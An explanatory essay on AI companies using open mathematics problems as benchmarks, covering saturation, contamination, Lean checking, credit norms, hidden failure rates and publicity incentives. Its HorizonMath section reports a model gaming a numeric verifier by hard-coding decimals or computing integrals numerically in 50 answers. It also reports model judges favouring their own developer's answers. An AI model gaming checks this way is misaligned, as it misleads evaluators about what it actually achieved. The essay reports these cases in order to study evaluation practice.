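# Unsolved Research Problems as AI Benchmarks: Incentives, Credit and the Norms of Mathematics

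## Benchmarks, open problems and how mathematics rewards a proof

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use to measure and compare their models. Most benchmarks work like school exams, with written questions, an answer key and a score for each model. Over the past year or so, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to try their models on open problems, which are precisely stated research questions that nobody is known to have answered. A benchmark of open problems starts without an answer key, and a model that passes it has produced new research. Most of these problems have come from mathematics, a field with old and fairly strict customs about who gets credit for a proof.

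### From school exercises to research questions

The first mathematical tests for language models were easy by human standards. GSM8K consists of word problems for schoolchildren, and MATH consists of questions from secondary-school competitions. *Soohak* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark curated by mathematicians, reports that models at first answered fewer than 10% of these problems correctly. Later models did so well that the tests became saturated, meaning that scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

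MMLU, a set of thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, also became saturated. It was the dominant general benchmark through 2023, until the strongest models consistently passed 90%, the level at which, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test stops distinguishing between them. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reproduces their method. The index is S = exp(−R²), where R is the spread of scores among the top five models, adjusted for the number of questions in the test. S is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. Akhtar and colleagues class saturation as very high when S is 0.9 or more. The index depends as much on the current models as on the questions, so a test can saturate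 while most people would still fail it.

Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or close hints to them, in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers gather training text from the web, which contains copies of the test files as well as blog posts and teaching materials that work through the same questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists deliberate contamination, in which developers add test questions to the training data to climb a leaderboard. Filters that delete exact copies miss paraphrases. A contaminated score overstates what the model can do, and according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), any information the test still provides is concentrated in its hardest questions.

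Testers responded with harder and newer questions. Humanity's Last Exam uses questions that every model tested had failed to answer, and LiveBench adds new ones each month. In mathematics, olympiad-style problems, which call for ingenuity but little specialist knowledge, gave way to research-level collections such as FrontierMath. Somebody generally knows the answers to research-level questions too, so those answers can leak. An open problem has no answer to leak and no obvious ceiling, but without an answer key testers have no simple way to mark attempts.

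### Problem lists and prizes

An open problem can be easy to state. Given a list of cities and the roads between them, is there a route that visits each city exactly once? Anyone can check a proposed route quickly, but nobody has found a method that always finds one quickly, or proved that no such method exists. This is one form of the P versus NP problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls such questions "lighthouses" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Mathematicians value them partly because a problem that has resisted every existing method probably needs a new one.

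Mathematicians have drawn up lists of open problems since at least August 1900, when David Hilbert described 23 to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris and hoped that they would guide the coming century's research. Solving one soon became a mark of rank as well, and Hermann Weyl, Hilbert's former student, later remarked that anyone who did so joined the honours class of the profession.

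Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, offered smaller prizes far more often. He posed hundreds of problems and offered cash for many of them, from a few dollars to several thousand, roughly according to how hard he thought they were. Endre Szemerédi earned $1,000 from him in the 1970s for a theorem about evenly spaced numbers. A long list of short questions, many with prizes that roughly indicate their difficulty, is already close to a benchmark in form, and AI companies have used it. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

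The best-known list after Hilbert's is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced in Paris in May 2000 to mark the centenary of his lecture there. The institute offered $1 million for the solution of each problem, with no time limit. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, appears on both lists. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the seven stood as follows by late November 2026.

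| Problem | Question in rough terms | State |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does a function attached to an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) show how plentiful its rational solutions are? | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Can further algebraic equations account for certain features of the shapes that algebraic equations define? | Open |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Can the equations of fluid flow break down in three dimensions? | OpenAI announced a proof of breakdown in September 2026; prize not awarded |
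| P versus NP | If answers are quick to check, are they also quick to find? | Open |
| Poincaré conjecture | Is a finite three-dimensional space without edges always a sphere, topologically, if every loop in it shrinks to a point? | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function, which bear on how the primes are distributed, have real part 1/2? | Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026; prize not awarded |
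| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | Does a rigorous quantum theory of this type exist in four dimensions, with a lowest mass above zero? | An OpenAI model constructed a theory; the mass gap is open |

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* lists among the aims of the prizes making the general public aware that mathematics still has an open frontier and recognising achievement "of historical magnitude". An AI company that announces a solution to one of the seven problems is therefore using a standard that mathematicians themselves set and publicised, a generation before any model could meet it.

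### From a proof to an accepted result

Work on a hard problem usually starts in private. Andrew Wiles spent seven years, largely in secret, on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He announced a proof in lectures in 1993. A journal sent the manuscript to referees, whose questions exposed a gap. Wiles repaired it in 1994 with Richard Taylor, a former student, and the proof was published in 1995.

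Today mathematicians normally post a preprint, a public draft that has not yet been refereed, between giving talks on a result and publishing it in a journal. The preprint's date matters for priority, which is recognition as the first to obtain a result. A mathematician who publishes while others are still working on the same question has scooped them, and they may have little to show for several years' effort. Authors are also expected to give attribution by naming the people and earlier works their result depends on.

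Work on a major solution continues after it is published. In September 2026, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, posted a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists describe a long and arduous round of talks, discussions and simplifications, ideally ending in a textbook treatment that a graduate student or even an undergraduate can study. Tao calls the late part of this work canonicalization. In a lecture quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), he defined it as the stage at which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

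The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its Millennium Prizes slowly. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, nobody can submit a solution directly to the institute. The institute considers a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. Perelman posted his preprints on the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. The institute announced his prize in 2010, and he declined it.

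A proof can advance a mathematician's career quickly. Howlett writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that by the summer of 2026 AI models were solving problems that, a few months earlier, would each have brought a young mathematician a prominent publication and a coveted tenure-track job. Sanderson (2026), who is known for his mathematical films, proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities give new and compelling explanations the sort of credit that new proofs of open problems have historically had, which implies that explanations currently receive less.

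The imbalance was doing harm long before AI. William Thurston described an example from his own career in a 1994 essay, and Understanding AI retells it. As a young man he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He received credit for the theorems, but he was much less successful at conveying the ideas behind the proofs, and other mathematicians left the subject.

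### Lean, and what a check can settle

Refereeing can take months or years, which is too slow for AI companies that want to know whether a model has just solved a problem. They have turned instead to Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The principle behind mechanical proof checking is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits Hilbert with defining a proof as a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a machine can do it. Lean is based on type theory, which differs in its details but also reduces checking to mechanical steps.

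Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Anyone can cite a theorem in Mathlib without proving it again. De Moura thinks mathematicians like Lean mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). If Lean accepts a stranger's proof of a lemma, others can use the lemma without relying on the stranger's reputation.

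For most of Lean's history, the obstacle to formalising proofs was labour. Hales led the effort to formalise his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The work used older software of the same kind and took about 20 work-years. AI has removed most of that labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had written in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify a paper.

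A report that "the proof is checked in Lean" still needs careful reading. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, lists four questions about such reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and no other, and whether it could be exploiting a bug in Lean itself.

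The first question is easy to underrate. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. The false statement compiles, although no proof of it could. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics and supplied Lean code for some 290 of the theorems. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of the papers is on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and its code establishes only a corollary. None of this counts against Lean. Where people have carried out all four checks, the result is about as certain as mathematics gets. Volunteers did so within a day for the Riemann hypothesis proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean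 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A proof checked in Lean can give certainty without understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute says a proof about fluid flow is worth having because "a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding." The two did tend to arrive together when a person had to find the proof and other people had to read it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He does not know, in his sense of the word, that they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. McBurnett quotes Buzzard's comment on the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

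Lean has also begun to affect priority. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow. Traditionally, mathematicians explained a proof in talks and drafts before it was generally accepted. With a machine check, they can claim a theorem and be certain of it before anyone has explained the proof.

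### The position in December 2026

Three years ago leading models struggled with arithmetic, and in 2025 they performed almost as well as the best secondary-school competitors. They now solve research problems that had been open for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls OpenAI's October release a watershed in the history of mathematics, but also complains that the papers are atrociously written, breach the community's expectations of attribution and are in some cases wrong.

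Hilbert and the Clay board picked problems they thought were important to mathematics. A company may pick one of the same problems because solving it would show what its model can do. The theorem would be just as true, but what changes when a company chooses a problem for that reason?

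## What solving an open problem shows about a model

When a model solves an open problem, the result is harder to interpret as evidence about the model than as mathematics, because one success does not show how often the model fails. A reader also needs to know where the problem came from, who or what checked the answer, and how many other problems the company tried. Since 2025, several research groups have built open-problem benchmarks that record at least some of this information.

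### How testers choose the problems

The UQ (Unsolved Questions) benchmark, from August 2025, covers much more than mathematics. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network where anyone can post a question for strangers to answer. They discarded about 99% by rule, keeping only questions that were at least two years old, had no answers and had a minimum number of views and votes. One language model attempted each remaining question, and another estimated how likely the attempt was to be correct and how likely an expert was to solve the question. They then removed questions that seemed easy, vague or a matter of opinion. That left 7,685, which human reviewers reduced to 500. Of these, 395 fall under science, which includes mathematics. Some of the others are quite different, such as identifying a novel from part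 of its plot.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, piloted FrontierMath: Open Problems early in 2026 and expanded it to 50 problems at the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) decides whether they are notable enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers. A problem in the lowest, "Moderately Interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution in the highest, "Breakthrough", would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

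HorizonMath also includes some physics. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the research literature for suitable problems, and human experts then cut the list to 113. Ten of the problems already have solutions and are used to calibrate the test.

Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs erdosproblems.com, a catalogue of the questions that Paul Erdős posed. Of its 1,217 problems, 652 were unsolved when Epoch AI published *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* in September 2026. Bloom picked 68 conjectures for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, looking for the most interesting and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom required that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human found it. They admit that this is "a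 very personal and subjective judgement".

### Grading without an answer key

Some open problems can be solved by producing an object that is hard to find but easy to check. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols occurs exactly once in every row and every column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible ordered pairs exactly once. Nobody knows whether three Latin squares of order 10 can all be orthogonal to one another. If a model printed three grids, a short program could immediately check whether they were Latin squares and whether each pair was orthogonal. FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath both rely on this difference between finding and checking, and Epoch's staff write a separate checking program, or verifier, for each problem.

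HorizonMath also asks for closed forms, meaning exact formulas for numbers that researchers can so far only compute approximately. One of its problems concerns an integral from physics whose value is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The checking program compares a formula with a precise numerical value and normally demands agreement to 20 decimal places. This one agrees to 140. Such agreement is very strong evidence, though it is no proof, and it invites a kind of cheating. A model can pass by typing in the decimals or by computing the integral numerically, which is no discovery at all. Wang and colleagues therefore have a language model inspect every answer for forbidden operations. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, produced 50 answers that matched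 the numbers and broke the rules. The best score on the whole benchmark is 13, so without the inspection the results would have been worthless.

A program can confirm that an object works but generally cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of its 50 problems have no solution its programs could accept, so the highest achievable score is unknown. In July 2026 it also withdrew two problems because their verifiers would not reliably have accepted a correct answer. Most open problems do not fit the format because they call for a proof of a general statement.

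FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean instead. A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. A separate program, Comparator, confirms that the submission proves exactly the assigned statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. It then reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core proof-checking software. The main drawback is that a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before translating it into Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but according to Epoch AI the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep theorem that the argument needed. A low score on a Lean benchmark may therefore greatly understate a model's mathematical ability.

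Expert referees can grade any proof in any style and judge whether it is new or well explained, as they do in the First Proof project. But experts are scarce. Nie and colleagues tested whether language models could judge answers instead, using Humanity's Last Exam, where they could compare each verdict with the known answer. When they simply asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether an answer was correct, only about 13% of the answers it accepted were right. The best arrangement they found combined two models, put each answer through several rounds of questions and required unanimity. Of the answers it accepted, 40% were right, and it rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers. Models also tended to overrate answers from their own developer's models, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of judge.

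Nie and colleagues therefore use the judges only to select answers for people to check. At least one model's answer passed the judges on 144 of the 500 questions. People checked 91 of these questions and accepted answers to ten. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the judges had missed. On the leaderboard that accompanies Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions*, GPT-5 has passed the judges on 88 questions, more than any other model, but no human has confirmed any of its answers. Checking is incomplete, so this may only mean that nobody has checked them yet.

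### Results so far

| Benchmark | Size | Who or what grades | Latest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UQ | 500 questions | Models screen the answers; people decide | People have accepted model answers to 10 |
| HorizonMath | 113 problems, 10 of them already solved | A program, with a model checking the rules | GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved 13, including 6 open ones |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 problems | A separate program for each problem | Provisional credit to AI for one problem in August 2026; several others carry the label "human + AI" |
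| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 conjectures | Lean | GPT-6 Astra solved 2 in the first scored run; 17 solved by anyone by 29 October 2026 |

Epoch AI gives no percentages for FrontierMath: Open Problems, and even a simple count depends on who gets the credit. The problem it provisionally credits to AI is to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic credited the solution to three people and Claude. In the same month, a team led by Huang solved a problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃. One team member thought it practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions sharply, and Epoch AI recorded the solution as human. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It suggests that anyone who needs a yes-or-no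 answer to whether AI solved a problem count these as AI solutions.

### The case for open problems

The first advantage of open problems is that models cannot have memorised the solutions. Every conjecture in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark was open in August 2026, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives June 2026 as the latest training cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested by the end of October.

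Open problems also leave far more room for improvement. FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers, was among the hardest tests of its kind, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on it. A pre-release version of the same model scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. The comparison is a little unfair because FrontierMath Erdős requires the model to write everything in Lean on a fixed budget, but Tier 4 could hardly measure any further improvement.

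Solving an open problem is also useful in itself, unlike giving another correct answer to an exam question. A correct answer on UQ may help the person who asked. One of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved, the first on Bloom's list, had been open since 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹) have this property, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set can never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

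It is harder to establish how much of the thinking behind such a result is new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a solution may combine known techniques in a way that nobody had tried, and that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to an existing method. A model that solves an open problem can't have copied a finished solution from its training data, but it may still have borrowed heavily from existing work.

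### The October 2025 Erdős claim

A problem can also be listed as open when somebody has already solved it. In October 2025, OpenAI staff were using GPT-5 to look into problems on Bloom's site. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that, after an initial post about a single problem, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made substantial progress on another eleven. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, repeated this in stronger terms, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

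Bloom publicly called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", and that "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025). Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who both worked for competitors, joined in the mockery, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), and Weil deleted the post.

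GPT-5's literature search was useful. Old papers are hard to find, particularly when their titles don't indicate the problem they solve, and Bloom could now correct ten entries. Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate, but "previously unsolved" was wrong because it presented ten existing solutions as new discoveries. OpenAI took more care in May 2026, when it announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, alongside the result.

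A thorough search for earlier papers would have prevented the mistake, but it would not have shown whether anyone had ever seriously attempted the problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) describes the ten as obscure, and Adamczewski and Bloom say the same of many of the Erdős problems that AI actually solved later. Mathematicians had forgotten those problems until the website drew attention to them again, and the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. The unit distance conjecture, by contrast, had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. A problem's age alone does not show whether mathematicians have spent fifty years trying to solve it or have ignored it since it appeared.

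### Difficulty is clear only afterwards

Even experts who know a problem well can misjudge it. Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture about hypergraphs, a generalisation of networks, in 2019. They could not prove it then or in several later attempts, and Brian contributed it to FrontierMath: Open Problems as "Moderately Interesting". In March 2026 it became the first problem in the benchmark to be solved by AI. Brian had predicted that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialist journal, and he still planned to write up the AI's solution after seeing it, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. In July Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough.

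The decision may well have been correct, but if testers re-examine only the problems a model has solved, they will tend to delete successes. Epoch evidently foresaw this, because it says that when it was unsure of a problem's tier, it chose the lower one to avoid downgrading the problem after it was solved.

Large collections make it even harder to judge the significance of a success. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences, which a program translated into Lean from an online encyclopedia. The paper acknowledges that it cannot reliably tell how much interest mathematicians have taken in them. A model that solved 50 of these conjectures would have produced 50 new results, but it would be difficult to say how impressive that was.

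### The formal statement may not be the intended one

Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. Adamczewski and Bloom examine a run by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who set a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had put into Lean by then. The agent resolved nine statements, which came from seven problems because the library splits some problems into parts and includes variants. It had settled only four of the seven problems beyond dispute.

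The ordinary English statement of Problem 741 was not quite precise enough to have one answer. The problem concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it, and mathematicians define density in several ways. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. No software error caused these different results.

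For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom selected the version of each problem that he thought best captured its spirit and reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated into Lean. Epoch AI still warned at the launch that errors might remain. Companies that announce results as they come have no such list. When OpenAI released ten results in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) warned that mathematicians still had to compare the formal statements with the open problems, and Kevin Buzzard's review of the October release suggests that the warning was fair.

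### Each problem works once

Once somebody publishes a solution, an open problem becomes like any exam question whose answer is on the internet, so Epoch AI retires solved problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems. Other researchers solved two of the problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), another open-problem benchmark, before the paper was finished. A quarter of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős were resolved in its first three months, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

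Once a model has solved an open problem, the problem is much less useful for testing later models, because nobody can easily tell whether they worked the answer out or remembered it. Adamczewski and Bloom propose to drop all problems solved before a model's training cutoff and to compare models on the rest. This is fair to the models, but the remaining set shrinks and consists of problems that nobody has managed to solve, so a new model could be considerably better than the last one and still score zero. Failures on solved problems are still somewhat informative, since a later model that cannot solve a problem an earlier one solved is presumably weaker, at least on that kind of problem.

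### The score depends on the budget

In the scored run of FrontierMath Erdős, each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave the same pre-release version of Astra a larger budget and more attempts, and it solved five. The scored run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

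Astra's official score depended partly on how its spending was calculated. OpenAI had not yet published prices for the model, so the testers used an older model's rates, and the real rates were about twice as high. By the time the real rates were known, Astra had disproved the 1931 conjecture in the scored run at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result from the score because it was over the limit. With a limit of $500, the score would have been at least three.

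Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, while Wang and colleagues generally allow one attempt on HorizonMath. A company working on its own can spend as much as it likes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) refers to earlier OpenAI work that used swarms of 10,000 agents. People can say "the model solved it" in all of these cases, but a model that needs $500 to solve a problem is much more useful to a mathematician than one that needs $5 million.

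### Unreported failures

Terence Tao discussed the evidence for what AI can do in his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he conjectures that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable fraction of research tasks "with reasonable levels of success, quality, supervision, and cost". A list of solved problems omits most of this information. Adamczewski and Bloom, who take up his criticisms, describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator".

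What a solved problem shows about a model depends on how many problems the model attempted. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 500 problems that have been open for decades, and that the attempts are independent. It then has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3% chance of solving at least one, and it solves five on average. If it solves one, its developer can truthfully announce that the model has solved a problem that had been open for decades. Many readers will take this to mean that the model can solve problems of that kind, even though it fails on an average of 99 out of every 100.

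The headline would be much the same for a model that was a good deal worse or a good deal better.

| Chance of solving each problem | Average number solved out of 500 | Chance of solving at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 5% | 25 | Over 99.999% |

A full record for the 1% model might list 500 problems, each attempted once, with five successes and 495 failures. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would then be about 0.4% to 2.3%. The record would also include the total cost, which at $300 an attempt would be $150,000, or $30,000 per solution. If the developer announced only the successful attempts, the cost would appear to be $300 per solution.

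The assumption that every problem is equally hard is false, and this affects what a developer should report. An average of 1% could also come from five problems that the model solves every time and 495 that it never solves. A second round of attempts would then solve nothing new, whereas if all the problems were equally hard it would solve about five more. The extra attempts on FrontierMath Erdős look closer to the uneven case. Astra solved one conjecture in six attempts out of six and another in four out of four. It solved two others only once in three attempts. It made 172 attempts on 56 further conjectures and solved none. Only repeated attempts at the same problem can reveal this pattern, so a company that stops as soon as it has a proof will not see it. Problems are also not fully independent. Seven of Bloom's 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have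 the same sum, and one good idea might conceivably settle all seven.

Outsiders usually cannot reconstruct the unreported failures. Anyone can try an Erdős problem at home, and people who get nowhere have little reason to report it. Companies can also test in private. Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers to help pay for the benchmark, and OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. A buyer can run its models on the problems as often as it likes and choose which results to publish. Epoch still tests new models and announces solutions, but in June it stopped showing failed attempts on the problem pages.

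OpenAI has since disclosed more. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the October 2026 release came with the number of problems attempted, an estimate of the computing used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues calculate from the figures that OpenAI reported results on roughly 9% of the problems it posed (372 of about 4,000). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so they put the rate of full solutions at about 6% of all the problems posed. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. The two rates need not conflict, because a success rate depends on the list of problems as much as on the model.

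A 6% success rate on thousands of research problems is extraordinary, and counting the failures doesn't make OpenAI's model look less capable. But the published record is incomplete. The 372 results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro or the equivalent, a figure that excludes the 3,600 or so problems that yielded nothing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of the results.

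## Why AI companies race to solve famous problems

Now that the older benchmarks are saturated, high scores on them are poor advertising, because few customers care about the difference between 97% and 98%. Solving a famous open problem is much easier to advertise, because mathematicians with no connection to the company have been saying for decades that the problem is hard, and only one company can be the first to solve it.

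### What a company gains

The most obvious gain is publicity. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the recent solutions to Paul Erdős's problems as "a series of PR coups" for the technology companies. Almost anyone can appreciate that a machine has answered a question mathematicians could not answer for 80 years, even though few can judge a construction from algebraic number theory. Daniel Spielman, one of the experts behind the First Proof project, told Scientific American that companies producing language models also write almost all the papers about people using them, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

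Solved problems also help to sell models. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results and credited them to an internal version of Astra, which it called its next major model. When it launched GPT-6 Astra about a month later, OpenAI mentioned solved open problems in the same paragraph as computer use, software engineering and professional work. Most customers will never need a new theorem, so this advertising works only if they assume that a model that can prove one can also do the work they need, such as accounting.

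Solving famous problems may also help AI companies recruit mathematicians, though this link is less clear. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, told Quanta that first-rate mathematicians have moved to AI companies partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is". The most prominent recruit is Jacob Tsimerman, who announced in July 2026, on the day he received a Fields Medal, that he was going to OpenAI. He joined its safety team, and told Understanding AI that he wanted to direct people into AI safety and that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. If OpenAI's results influenced his decision, it may have been because they alarmed him.

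The effect on investors is the hardest to document. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, writes that the industry has come to regard theoretical mathematics as an essential step towards artificial general intelligence. Investors who share this view would treat a solved problem as evidence that a company is getting closer to that goal. Harris does not estimate the size of this effect, which would be difficult to separate from everything else that affects a company's valuation.

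All this gives companies a reason to exaggerate. The Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles that thousands of mathematicians have signed, includes this complaint in a passage that Tangermann quotes in *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI*. Companies also have a reason to be right, because a false claim about a famous problem attracts almost as much attention as a true one. OpenAI learned this in October 2025, when its staff presented ten existing solutions as new.

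### The reasons companies give

The companies describe mathematics as a good test of reasoning and a route to useful science. In its announcement of the unit distance result, OpenAI (2026) points out that mathematical problems are precise, that people can check proposed proofs, and that a long argument only works if every part holds. It expects the same reasoning abilities to be useful in biology, engineering and medicine, and above all in AI research. After its Navier–Stokes proof in September, OpenAI said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress and did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize.

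Anthropic's reasons are similar. Its co-founder Tom Brown, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), said that many aspects of science are "a combination of engineering plus mathematics" and that models could become once-in-a-generation scientists in some fields within a year. Kohli and Rives (2025) of Google DeepMind put more emphasis on collaboration in *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*. They announced funding and access to Google's models for five research institutions, and said this would create a feedback loop between fundamental research and applied AI.

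A company can sincerely believe that mathematics is an excellent test and still prefer the version of the test that makes the best announcement. Its choice of problems shows more about its motives than its stated reasons do. The best way to measure a model's success rate is to test it on a large collection of fairly dull problems. In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team of 24 ran the company's Gemini model on 700 of the Erdős conjectures that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. According to Quanta, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In September, by contrast, OpenAI set its agents on every open Millennium Prize Problem and "a few other high-impact problems", as its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains. When the agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems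 to Navier–Stokes, which now looked the most promising. Choosing a handful of problems and shifting effort to whichever is going best makes sense if the aim is one spectacular success, though it is a poor way to estimate a success rate.

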